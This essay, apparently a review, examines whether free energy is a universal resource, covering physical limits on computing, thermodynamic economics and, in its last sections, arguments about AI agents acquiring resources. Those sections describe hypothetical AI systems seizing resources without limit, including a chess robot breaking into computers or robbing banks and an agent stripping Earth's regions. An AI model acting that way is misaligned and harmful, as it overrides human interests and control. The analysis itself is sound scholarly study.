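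Lloyd treats each operation as a change to a distinct state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a machine for which this is wrong. An internal clock counts the gates as the machine applies them, starting in a superposition of about as many readings as there are gates. Steps that do nothing, placed at the beginning and end, keep this spread from overlapping with the real work. The moving superposition overlaps heavily with where it was a moment earlier, so the whole computation passes through only about three distinct states, however many gates it has. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because their timings are correlated.

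In this design, doubling the number of gates halves the speed but cuts the energy to a quarter, so the ratio of speed to energy has no upper limit. In a worked example, the probability that the machine has finished the computation is at least 88 per cent. The theorem still holds because it counts distinct states, but Jordan argues that a limit on computing speed also requires assumptions about how densely engineers can pack information and how fast signals can travel. If he is right, space and the speed of light matter even more than Lloyd's figures suggest. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports his objection alongside Lloyd's interpretation, but *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives a limit on the total number of operations, 2Et/(πħ), from the theorem alone.

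### How much memory fits in a given space

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the information in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate for radiation. The holographic bound depends only on the surface area of a region, and Bekenstein, in *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, puts it at some 10⁶⁶ bits for a device a centimetre across. He regards it as too loose to matter for foreseeable technology. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) calculates that a modern hard drive is a factor of 10²⁸ below the Bekenstein bound.

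An agent with unlimited room could store any amount of information with a fixed amount of energy. *Complexity, action, and black holes* gives the example of thermal radiation in a box. The radiation's entropy grows as (ER)^(3/4), where E is its energy and R is the width of the box. Making the box 16 times wider with the same energy increases its capacity eightfold. The radiation also gets colder, so each bit changes more slowly.

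In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) test whether the Bekenstein bound limits information by asking how much a receiver can get from a communication channel. The bound limits ordinary bits and qubits, but it does not generally limit "zero-bits" unless both the sender and the receiver are restricted. Zero-bits are a weaker resource that lets a receiver check a quantum message against a guess but not read it out.

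### What a small memory can do in a long time

Suppose a machine has to work out who wins a game of 100 moves, with ten choices at each move, if both sides play perfectly. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible games. The machine can go through them one at a time, remembering only the current game and the best result so far at each move, which takes a few hundred bits.

P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the set it can solve with the same limit on memory instead of time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

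An ordinary computer cannot keep computing for that long, because it uses free energy at every step. If the game-solving machine erased just one bit per game, it would need at least 2.9 × 10⁷⁹ joules at 300 kelvin. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield only about 10⁷⁰ joules. A reversible machine does not have to erase those bits, but at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ games a second, its search would take about 6 × 10⁴¹ years.

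### How much unlimited negentropy is worth

The forum post behind the earlier example of applying a function 128 times concludes from reversible computing that a machine needs only about as many bits of negentropy as it has bits of memory. With that much, it could compute anything it could compute with unlimited negentropy, given somewhat more time and memory. The total amount of computation in the far future would then depend mainly on time and space. The post suggests that simulated civilisations could easily run for 10^(10²⁵) steps if nothing else limited them. To go through that many different states, a machine needs about 3.3 × 10²⁵ bits of memory, which would take roughly three kilograms of matter at one bit per nucleus.

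Bennett's general scheme puts numbers on the "modest" increase in time and memory that unlimited negentropy would be worth. For kⁿ steps of an ordinary program, it needs (2k − 1)ⁿ calls and n(k − 1) + 1 registers, each large enough for the program's whole state. For an agent with time for 10⁴⁰ calls:

| Method | Program steps completed | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, k = 2 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 85 |
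| Reversible, k = 1,000 | about 2 × 10³⁶ | 12,000 |
| Unlimited free energy | 10⁴⁰ | 1 |

Free energy therefore lets an agent with plenty of memory complete about 4,000 times as many steps, and an agent with little memory several hundred trillion times as many. The increase is modest only by the standards computer scientists use to compare growth rates. But these figures are for a method that works on any program, and a program designed to be reversible, such as the game search, can avoid most of the overhead.

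Participants in the discussion raised three complications:

- **Errors.** Suppose that the game search suffers one error every 10⁴⁰ steps. It would still have 10⁶⁰ errors to correct, and recording when and where each one happened takes about 140 bits. Clearing those records at 300 kelvin takes at least 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much as the Sun emits in about 30 million years. The post's conclusion therefore requires error rates that fall as computations get longer.
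- **Repeated runs.** A machine with S bits of memory has 2^S possible states, and once it has been through all of them it can only repeat itself. More negentropy is then useless to an agent that wants each answer once, but an agent that values repeated runs could use it to fit in more of them.
- **Speed.** If a computation visits only a fraction X of the possible states, unlimited negentropy could make it something like 1/X times faster. For a program that visits 10²⁰ of the states of a 100-bit memory, that is about ten billion times.

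The answer to the post's title question, how much negentropy matters, therefore depends on the agent's memory, its error rate and how long it is willing to wait.

### A shuffled pack with a record of its order

Someone shuffles a pack of cards and writes down the order. For a person without the list, the pack has 226 bits of entropy, and sorting it takes at least 226 kT ln 2 of work. A person with the list knows where every card in the same pack has to go, so that minimum does not apply. For that person, the pack is also a very small store of fuel. A perfect engine could extract 226 kT ln 2 of work from it by letting heat shuffle it again, just as a demon can use a tape that holds the digits of pi.

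Once the pack is sorted, the list no longer describes anything, and erasing it takes as much free energy as it saved, 226 kT ln 2. Knowledge saves more when it applies to many things. If a machine has shuffled 10,000 packs into the same order, one list is enough to sort them all. Even without a list, an agent can use one pack as a guide to sort the other 9,999, and then spend that energy only on sorting the guide pack.

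Zhao, Zhang and Preskill (2025), in *Learning to erase quantum states*, extend this to quantum states, where a single copy is not enough to reveal what the state is. A source produces many copies of one of m possible states, and the agent does not know which. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Run a reversible learning program on a number of copies proportional to log m, and identify the state.
2. Write the answer into a spare memory, then uncompute the program, which almost exactly restores the copies.
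3. Use the answer to turn every copy into a blank one.
4. Erase the answer, which takes kT ln 2 × log₂ m of work.

Only step 4 has a minimum energy requirement, and that minimum does not depend on the number of copies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning itself has no fundamental minimum energy requirement.

*Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but it rests on different assumptions. In its model, an agent that draws work from an unknown source has to measure each state as it arrives. It loses some of the work as heat while it learns, and the paper calls this loss a fundamental cost of learning. Zhao and colleagues instead let the agent keep many copies in a quantum memory and process them reversibly before acting. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) considers the same problem. An agent that measures some copies purely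 to identify the state can no longer get work from those copies. The paper shows that learning and extracting work at the same time is exponentially better for qubits in a pure state, which has zero entropy for anyone who knows it.

### Free energy that is there but out of reach

Zhao and colleagues also show that an agent may be unable to find the pattern in any reasonable time. If certain standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, a short quantum program can use a secret key to generate states that no fast procedure can distinguish from random ones. From N copies of such a state on n qubits, an agent with the key can extract nearly nN kT ln 2 of work. Without the key, no fast procedure can extract more than about (log₂ N)/n of that amount, which is 2 per cent for a million copies of a 1,000-qubit state.

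The other 98 per cent is free energy by the usual definition, since the entropy of the whole collection is low. An agent could extract it by trying every key, but the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of qubits. More free energy from elsewhere would not give the agent the key.

Not knowing a system's state matters much less when many identical copies are available. *Universal work extraction in quantum thermodynamics* (2025) proves that, given enough copies, a single fixed procedure can extract work from any finite quantum system at the same rate as one designed for a known state. The procedure uses the symmetry between the copies instead of determining the full state. Biswas and Winter (2026), in *From the Unknown to the Desired*, get a similar result without an unlimited heat bath. Their procedure estimates only the entropy and the average energy, with a measurement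 so coarse that it hardly disturbs the copies. These theorems fix the size of each system, let the number of copies grow and do not limit the running time, so they do not conflict with the hard cases.

Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Black Box Work Extraction*, prove that a single copy of a random state yields almost no work if it is part of a much larger random system. They present this as a result about unknown states, but they bound the most work that anyone could extract without a heat bath, even with complete knowledge of the state. The theorem therefore mainly shows that such states contain little extractable work.

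An agent also needs a machine that can use the free energy available. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, but in 1850 nobody knew how to do this, and people used uranium to colour glass.

### Making matter from energy

Energy can turn into matter, but in every reaction observed so far, new protons and neutrons appear with an equal number of antiparticles. Making a kilogram of ordinary matter therefore also makes a kilogram of antimatter, and the two together take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules. At perfect efficiency, the electricity that data centres used in 2025 could make about ten kilograms of ordinary matter. If the agent recovered that energy by reacting the antimatter with ordinary matter, it would end up with no more matter than it started with.

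Conservation laws are the general obstacle. In the setting Biswas and Winter study, an agent can convert many copies of one state into another only if the two states have the same entropy and the same average amount of every conserved quantity. An agent can use negentropy to make up a difference in entropy, but it has to get a missing conserved quantity from somewhere else. Lloyd notes that a black hole could form and evaporate without conserving the number of protons and neutrons, but nobody has a way to use this.

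Changing one element into another takes less energy, but still a lot if the product is heavy. The masses of the atoms imply that turning iron into gold takes at least 9 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, slightly more than fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases. Separating gold from an ore that contains one gram per tonne takes at least 200,000 joules per kilogram, about 450 million times less. Real mines need far more, but mining gold is still much easier than making it. By contrast, fusing hydrogen into any element up to iron releases energy.

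The same conservation rule limits how much of an object's energy an agent can use. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into iron would release about 8 × 10¹⁴ joules, less than 1 per cent of its mass energy. The rest stays in the matter, so Lloyd's fastest computers would need a way to release it, which nobody has.

### Needed, sufficient or scarcest

Calling negentropy a universal resource could mean that every goal requires some of it, that enough of it would achieve any goal, or that every agent will run short of it before anything else.

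Nearly every goal needs a supply of negentropy, except goals that are downhill in free energy, which supply their own. But every goal also takes time, and every agent needs matter to hold its memory and its tools, so being necessary does not set negentropy apart from time and matter.

Negentropy is not sufficient for every goal. No amount of it can make a signal cross a machine faster than light, reveal a well-hidden key in a reasonable time, or increase the number of protons in the universe by any known process. An agent can use it to collect and sort existing matter, which is often all a goal requires. Premise 2 therefore needs a further condition. An agent can convert free energy into what a goal needs only if it has the other ingredients within reach and knows how to use them.

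Which resource is scarcest depends on the agent and on how fast it works. Lloyd's one-litre computer would need the power of the Sun to correct its errors at full speed, but far less if it ran slowly. A slow machine with good components would probably run out of memory first, and more free energy would help it only if there were matter nearby to build more memory from.

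## Energy as the master resource in economics

Prices offer evidence about which resources are scarce, because people pay more for what is hard to get. Several scientists and economists have argued that energy, or low entropy, is the resource behind all the others, and some go further, arguing that the energy needed to make a thing determines what it is worth. Few people dispute the economic version of premise 1, which Physics Today's *Thermodynamics and economics* presents as a constraint from the second law that every economic process must reduce the work available. People disagree about how much follows from that constraint.

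### One-way production

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist and Nobel laureate, was among the first to bring thermodynamics into economics. In the 1920s he argued that real wealth comes from a flow of energy and wears out, whereas debt grows by compound interest whatever happens to the wealth behind it. At 5 per cent interest, an unpaid debt of £100 grows to about £13,000 in a century, while grain stored for that long would become worthless.

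The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made the same connection without knowing of Soddy's work (Couix, 2019, *Natural resources in the theory of production*). In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he described production as "a continuous transformation of low entropy into high entropy", which ends as waste. A lump of coal, for example, can be burned only once, although money can circulate indefinitely. Georgescu-Roegen argued that production cannot be circular, even though textbooks often draw the economy as a circle in which households supply labour to firms and firms supply goods to households.

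He concluded that the low entropy in our surroundings decreases continuously and irrevocably. That is true of coal and oil on any timescale that matters to people. Sunlight, however, keeps arriving at a nearly steady rate, so production can be irreversible without having to shrink. The entropy law limits how much an economy can do with a given supply of free energy, but it doesn't by itself make that supply run down on any timescale that matters to economists.

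### Whether matter runs down too

Georgescu-Roegen held that matter degrades as well as energy. Coins wear thin and tyres shed rubber, and the particles scatter so widely that nobody can collect them all. He came to regard this as a fourth law of thermodynamics. It led him to reject the "steady-state economy" of his former student Herman Daly, which keeps the population and the stock of goods constant. Even a constant stock cannot last if some matter is lost for good every year.

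The physicist and economist Robert Ayres disagreed. *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (Ayres, 1999) argues that the second law does not rule out total recycling, and that nature provides counterexamples to the claim that it is impossible. A stable recycling economy needs an outside source of exergy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material to make up for slow recovery. If an economy scatters one tonne of copper a year and its machines can recover 1 per cent of the scattered copper each year, the scattered stock grows until it levels off at 100 tonnes.

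The minimum work of separation supports Ayres on the physics. Suppose that copper dissolves in the sea until each kilogram of water holds 0.2 micrograms. An ideal process could separate a kilogram of copper from the water with about 900,000 joules, the heat from burning 30 grams of coal. But that kilogram is spread through five million tonnes of water, and lifting that water by one metre takes about 50,000 times as much energy. Georgescu-Roegen was therefore wrong that a law of nature prevents the copper from being recovered, though he may be right that recovering it is not worthwhile.

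*The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* (Sá Earp and Romeiro, 2013) defends a version of his claim. It argues that each round of production and recycling must leave some matter and energy in the environment, because otherwise production would be a perpetual motion machine. That would follow if the economy had no outside source of free energy. But an economy that runs on sunlight can collect its scattered matter without breaking the second law, as long as it sends the entropy into space as heat.

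### Measuring value in joules

An energy theory of value makes a stronger claim than either side in that debate. *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (Costanza and Herendeen, 1984) states that such a theory holds in an economy if economic value is proportional to a suitable measure of energy. The ecologist Howard Odum proposed one measure, emergy, which is all the sunlight that went directly or indirectly into making something.

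Robert Costanza, who had studied under Odum, reported in 1980 that the values of goods in the United States were indeed proportional to the energy embodied in them. Robert Herendeen challenged the result the next year, and their joint paper was an attempt to settle the argument. They divided the economy into 87 sectors. The energy embodied in a sector's output is the fuel it uses itself plus the energy embodied in everything it buys. If each sector j makes one product,

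E_j + Σ ε_i U_ij = ε_j X_j,

where E_j is the sector's own energy input, U_ij its purchases from sector i in dollars, X_j its output in dollars, and ε the embodied energy per dollar. This gives 87 equations for 87 unknown values of ε. If prices were exactly proportional to embodied energy, every ε would be the same.

Costanza and Herendeen found that the dollar value of a sector's output correlated strongly with the energy embodied in its inputs in 1963, 1967 and 1972. The correlation was much weaker when they counted only the fuel each sector used itself, or left out the energy embodied in labour and government. Lavine and Butler (1982), in *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*, used a measure like Odum's, which starts from sunlight, and reported that embodied energy might explain 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in value across 87 sectors.

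These correlations are less impressive than they look. The sectors' outputs in dollars span more than four orders of magnitude, and a big industry has both more sales and more energy use than a small one. The totals can therefore line up well even if energy per dollar varies a lot. Costanza and Herendeen's figures for 1967, converted here to megajoules per 1972 dollar, show how much it varied:

| Sector | Energy counted where it is extracted | Energy counted where it is burned |
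|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 3,550 | 68 |
| Electric utilities | 498 | 66 |
| Chemical products | 141 | 366 |
| Food | 90 | 100 |
| Real estate | 39 | 33 |

Even in the right-hand column, which fits the theory better, a dollar of chemicals embodies 11 times as much energy as a dollar of real estate. The figure for coal also differs between the columns by a factor of 50. The left-hand column includes the heat the coal will give when burned. The right-hand column assigns that heat to whoever burns the coal, so the figure for coal is little more than the energy used to mine it. Costanza and Herendeen defend the second method as more consistent with how such tables treat transport, but a theory of what coal is worth should not depend so heavily on this choice.

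Other economists called the calculation circular. The method traces energy between sectors by following dollar payments, then compares the result with dollars. It also treats household energy use as the energy needed to supply labour, so each dollar a sector pays in wages adds the energy that households use per dollar to that sector's total. Since every sector pays wages, this brings the values of ε closer together. Herendeen himself had suspected that the correlation was an artefact of this step. Tests on a four-sector example and on the full model persuaded him and Costanza that it was not, except in one limited case, but they could not find a general proof.

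Joules also differ in quality. In 1967, delivering a joule of electricity took 3.75 joules of primary energy, such as the heat in coal or crude oil, while delivering a joule of coal took 1.01. Costanza and Herendeen weight each fuel by these numbers, which makes electricity 3.7 times as valuable as coal. But electricity's price per joule was about 16 times that of coal at the mine, calculated by dividing sales by output in their tables. The price of electricity has to cover power stations and cables as well as fuel, and buyers will pay more for energy that can run a motor or a lamp on demand.

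The more basic objection is that the theory leaves out scarcity and demand. Drilling a dry well takes as much energy as drilling one that strikes water. A house in a city center may take no more energy to build than the same house in a remote village, but it sells for far more. When a fashion ends, last year's coats drop in price, although their embodied energy hasn't changed.

Defenders of the theory can always reply that market prices are wrong. Resilience's *Energy, ecology, and economics revisited* reports that emergy per dollar of world output has fallen by about a third since 1970, and treats this as a loss in the value of money. Someone who doesn't already accept the theory could interpret the same fall to mean that people are getting more of what they want from each unit of energy.

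Even economists who think thermodynamics should reshape their subject reject the energy theory of value. In *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies*, Daly says his opponents commonly make the mistake of thinking that the entropy law implies this theory.

### Can capital replace resources?

Premise 2 is about turning free energy into other things. Economists have argued more about the opposite exchange, in which machines and ideas take the place of energy and materials. In 1974 Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz each published a model of an economy that depends on a resource in finite supply. As Couix sets them out, both use the production function

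Q = K^α R^β L^γ, with α + β + γ = 1,

where Q is output, K capital (machines, buildings and so on), R the flow of the resource and L labour. Stiglitz's version also multiplies output by a factor for technical progress.

This economy produces nothing without the resource, but there is no upper limit to how much it can produce from each unit of it. Suppose that α is 0.25, β is 0.05 and labour stays constant. If the resource flow halves, 15 per cent more capital keeps output the same. If the flow drops to a thousandth, four times the capital is enough.

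Solow found that such an economy, with a constant population and no technical progress, could maintain a constant level of consumption forever if α is greater than β. If output and investment stay constant, capital grows in proportion to time t, and the resource flow can shrink roughly as t^(−α/β). Total resource use over all time is then finite only if α/β exceeds 1. In Stiglitz's version, technical progress that raises output by λ a year can instead keep consumption per head constant, as long as the population grows more slowly than λ/β. With β at 0.05, technical progress of only 0.1 per cent a year would support population growth of just under 2 per cent.

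Georgescu-Roegen criticised these models in the 1970s and got little response. Daly repeated the criticism in a special issue of *Ecological Economics* in 1997, three years after Georgescu-Roegen died. According to Costanza (1997) in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*, Daly's paper was almost a direct challenge to Solow and Stiglitz, and the editors saw a good opportunity for them to respond.

Daly compared the production function to a recipe. The recipe requires some flour, sugar and eggs, but lets the cook make the cake a thousand times bigger with the same ingredients if he will "stir faster and use bigger bowls and ovens". Since matter is conserved, the cake cannot weigh more than its ingredients.

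Solow answered that the entropy law has no immediate practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". Daly replied that its consequences are quite practical, since nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Stiglitz (1997) gave a fuller defence in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, writing that the models are meant for the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody takes their infinite horizon seriously. Over that period, more precise machines can reduce waste. A drinks can used far less aluminium than one from a few years before, and a pocket calculator had replaced many pounds of calculating machinery. Most importantly, he measured output by the value of its services instead of its weight.

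This last point answers the cake argument, because a better cake can be worth more without being heavier. Ayres, who shared many of Daly's concerns, also denied that a given amount of material can provide only a finite amount of service. The time horizon is a weaker defence because, as Couix points out, Solow had earlier judged one of his assumptions by whether it suited the timescale of finite resources, which is a long-run standard.

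Georgescu-Roegen inferred from Carnot's limit on heat engines that technology must have a maximum efficiency in everything, but this general claim also had a gap. Couix objects that the limit does not carry over directly even to Georgescu-Roegen's own example, fuel extraction, because the oil from a well is not a transformation of the energy used to drill it. Physics sets a minimum free energy for some tasks, such as separating carbon dioxide from air, but not for others, such as moving a crate across a level floor. An economy could therefore increase some services far more than others without using more free energy.

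Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the production function above. If it is less than 1, a finite stock of the resource can yield only a finite total output. If it is more than 1, the economy could do without the resource altogether. Stiglitz cited estimates above 1 but admitted that a pessimist could expect the elasticity to fall as resources become scarcer. Data from economies with plentiful fuel cannot rule out such a fall.

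### What a 10 per cent cut in energy would do

The exponent β has a second meaning. It is the output elasticity of the resource, the percentage by which output changes when the resource changes by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. Standard theory has a simple way to find it. A firm that maximises its profit buys energy until the last joule adds output worth exactly its price p. Multiplying by the amount of energy E and dividing by output Y gives

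(E/Y) × ∂Y/∂E = pE/Y.

The left side is the output elasticity and the right side is energy's share of costs. Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014), in *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium of neoclassical economics*, put the cost shares at about 5 per cent for energy, 25 per cent for capital and 70 per cent for labour in industrial countries in the second half of the twentieth century.

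They reject the rule and estimate the elasticities from the historical record. Their production function makes output depend on the ratios between capital, labour and energy, and they choose its parameters to match past output as closely as possible. The results predict very different losses from a 10 per cent cut in energy with capital and labour unchanged:

| Source of the estimate | Output elasticity of energy | Loss of output |
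|---|---|---|
| Share of costs | 0.05 | 0.5 per cent |
| United States, 1960–96 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 3.5 per cent |
| Germany, 1960–2000 | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 4.7 per cent |
| German industry, 1960–99 | 0.52 ± 0.09 | 5.2 per cent |
| Japanese industry, 1965–92 | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 7.3 per cent |

In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, the cut would reduce output by $150 billion according to the cost-share figure and by about $1 trillion according to the American estimate.

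Kümmel and Lindenberger's estimated elasticity for capital is higher than the one for energy in the United States (0.51 against 0.35), but lower in Germany (0.38 against 0.47) and in Japanese industry (0.18 against 0.73). If those values stayed constant and all energy came from a finite stock, only the American economy would meet Solow's condition for constant consumption without technical progress.

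Kümmel and Lindenberger attribute the gap to limits on what firms can choose. The derivation of the cost-share rule assumes that a firm can use any mix of capital, labour and energy. But a factory cannot use more energy than its machines are built for, and it can replace workers only as far as existing technology allows. Firms would like to use more energy and fewer workers because energy is cheap and labour is expensive, but they reach these limits before they get to the mix at which the rule would hold. Giraud and Kahraman (2014) also find good reasons to think that the elasticity of energy generally differs from its cost share.

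Ayres and Benjamin Warr got similar elasticities for the United States from 1900 to 1998, using useful work, which is exergy multiplied by the efficiency with which machines convert it. This measure already includes most of the century's improvements in engines and power stations, so some of the growth they attribute to energy comes from technical progress. Ayres and van den Bergh (2013), in *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth*, infer that it is unsafe to assume growth will continue along its historical trend.

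During the oil crisis of 1973–75, energy inputs fell by up to 7 per cent. The cost-share rule predicts that a fall of that size would reduce output by 0.35 per cent, but Kümmel and Lindenberger note that the actual drops were up to ten times as large. The crisis is an imperfect test of the rule, however, because a recession with some other cause would also reduce energy use, since idle factories burn less fuel.

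The same difficulty affects the long-run estimates. Output, capital and energy all grew for most of the period, and series that share a trend can appear closely related even when neither drives the other. *How Dependent is Growth from Primary Energy? (2014)* warns that leaving out important variables can produce this kind of spurious regression, and that results in this field often depend on the sample and the countries studied. Adding capital, labour and energy efficiency to its own analysis hardly changes the estimated dependence on energy.

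Kümmel and Lindenberger's close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it seems. They let two parameters of the production function change over time, and for Germany they use five coefficients to describe those changes, including the break at reunification. A model with that many adjustable coefficients can fit past output well even if the theory behind it is wrong. Some of the estimates are also very uncertain. For example, the elasticity of labour in the United States is 0.14 ± 0.14. None of the data series runs past 2000.

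Part of the disagreement may come from mixing up sudden cuts with gradual ones. If a tenth of the fuel disappears overnight, some lorries stop and some furnaces go cold, because firms can't replace them in a week. If the same cut takes 20 years, firms can switch to lorries and furnaces that need less fuel. The higher estimates are more plausible for sudden cuts than for gradual ones.

### Necessary but cheap

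An economy can be unable to function without energy even when energy is a small share of costs. In the production function with β at 0.05, the resource earns only a twentieth of income. A 10 per cent cut in the resource reduces output by half a per cent and a 90 per cent cut reduces it by 11 per cent, but a complete cut reduces it to zero. A real economy would probably suffer far more from the 90 per cent cut, as Daly's side would insist.

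People would die without water, but where it is plentiful they pay very little for another litre. A price reflects what one more unit would add, given how much people already have, rather than what they would lose if they had none. Energy can therefore be necessary for everything an economy produces and still be a poor measure of what the products are worth. Its price can also change quickly. If other inputs are bad substitutes for energy, its share of costs will rise as it becomes scarce, and its past share of 5 per cent will be a poor guide.

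Georgescu-Roegen wrote that a thing must have low entropy to have economic value, but that low entropy is not enough. His example was a poisonous mushroom, which has low entropy but no economic value. Critics often accuse his followers of missing this distinction.

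## From needing some free energy to wanting unlimited amounts

Premise 3 is that an agent with more free energy can achieve nearly every goal better or more reliably. Premises 1 and 2 alone would allow an agent to use a little free energy and then stop. Whether it keeps going depends on how much each extra unit adds to its goal and how much the agent must give up to get it.

### The chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls the tendency of advanced AI systems to acquire resources a "drive". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to acquire both. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It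 also has a reason to hurry, because it can use early gains for longer and rivals may take whatever it leaves.

Omohundro adds a "resource balance principle", under which a rational agent divides its resources so that one more unit would help its goal equally in any use. If extra processors would help more than extra memory, the agent should shift resources from memory to processors. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources. A chess robot should play chess once another hour of gathering power would add less to its goal than an hour of play.

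Bostrom argues that a highly capable AI might never have all the resources it can use, because it can always put spare ones into backups, defences or further computation. This applies even to a machine with no social life, although people gather more than they need largely for comfort and status. Even an agent that cared about only one planet could use the rest of the galaxy to calculate better plans for that planet and to guard it. Expansion also takes fewer resources as technology matures. An agent that can build a self-copying spacecraft needs to build only one, because the copies can continue the expansion.

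### Stripping a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. The universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources in a region determine what the agent can do there. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. When the agent halts, its score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states:

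U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent carries out the feasible plan with the highest score. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it borrows and produces something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. (Their formal definition requires the resources to come back at every step, so the panels qualify only if a single step covers both construction and payback.) They prove three theorems:

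1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

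The proof of the first theorem adds the cheap lunch to a best plan. This changes nothing in the other regions, and the agent doesn't care what happens in this one, so the score is the same whether the agent strips the region or leaves it alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of m bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or it can use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If it gives no weight to region h, and the other regions together start with at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all of region h's bits, or all but one, to power flips elsewhere. If it gives weight to region h, it sets some of the bits there to 1 and burns nearly all the remaining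 zeros. Either way, it changes the region to suit its own goal, which would be bad for anyone living there who had other preferences.

Burning an ordered bit for energy is physically realistic, since Maxwell's demon does the same with a blank tape. The energy the model requires to flip a bit is less realistic. Turning a known 0 into a 1 is logically reversible, so with ideal equipment and plenty of time, the agent could set every 0 to 1 using almost no energy. It would then need region h's order only to repair bits that were already disordered, which the model does not allow.

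### What the theorems assume

In the model, extra resources never do harm. The agent does not have to guard or repair its stores, although real stores need some upkeep. Only the final state counts towards the score, so the agent loses nothing by spending a long time acquiring resources. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent got its resources, because it adds up the regions separately. The agent knows what every action will do, so its plans for gaining resources never go wrong. The model includes other agents only as parts of a region whose behaviour the agent can predict.

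These assumptions matter most for the first theorem, which describes a tie. Any loss from interfering with the region, however small, would break the tie in favour of leaving it alone. The second and third theorems depend less on the assumptions because they compare a gain with a loss.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that its plants and animals hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, or ten days' worth of sunlight. They argue that an agent indifferent to the Earth would leave it alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, even though space contains far more energy.

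That is right for an agent with no concern for the Earth, but the smaller the gain from taking the Earth's energy, the less concern is needed to protect the planet. The Earth absorbs about one three-billionth of the Sun's output. An agent that already used all the rest, and valued energy in proportion to its amount, would gain about one part in three billion by taking the Earth's share. It would leave the Earth alone if keeping the planet as it is mattered more to it than that gain. A different kind of concern for the Earth might not protect it, because the agent could satisfy that concern by rearranging the planet.

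### How much certainty is worth

An agent can achieve some goals completely. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make 32 paperclips, which takes a little wire and very little energy. He argues that the machine might still acquire resources without limit. After making the paperclips, it could keep checking that there were 32 and gather more resources for further checks. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but a machine that maximised its chance of success would continue as long as no other action was better.

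*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that reasoning of this kind needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and considers accounts based on probability, among others. On the simplest probability-based account, the extra checks promote the goal if they make success even slightly more likely.

Suppose each unit of free energy halves an agent's chance of failure. After n units the chance of failure is 2⁻ⁿ, and the nth unit adds 2⁻ⁿ to the chance of success. The first unit adds a half, the tenth about one part in a thousand, and the thirtieth about one part in a billion. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent always has a reason to acquire more.

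The agent may have a better reason not to fetch more energy, because doing so could start a fire that melts the paperclips. If each unit brings a one-in-a-billion risk of ruining the goal, the agent stops after 29 units, because the thirtieth would add slightly less to the chance of success than it would take away. If fetching each unit were a thousand times safer, the agent would take only ten more. For it to want one unit from each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, the risk per unit would have to be below one in 10^(30 billion).

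This limit also applies to Bostrom's self-copying spacecraft. A single launch can give an agent access to a vast amount of energy, but if the agent has already reduced its chance of failure to one in a billion, the extra energy can raise its chance of success by at most one in a billion. If the launch is more likely than that to go badly wrong, the agent should not launch.

The result depends on how quickly extra resources reduce the chance of failure. The table shows how many units an agent would acquire before the downside of acquiring another outweighed the benefit. Both are measured on a scale where complete success at a bounded goal is worth 1.

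| What n units achieve | Cost of 10⁻⁶ per unit | Cost of 10⁻⁹ | Cost of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded goal, chance of failure 2⁻ⁿ | 19 | 29 | 39 |
| Bounded goal, chance of failure 1/n | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| Unbounded goal, value ln n | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Unbounded goal, value n | No limit | No limit | No limit |

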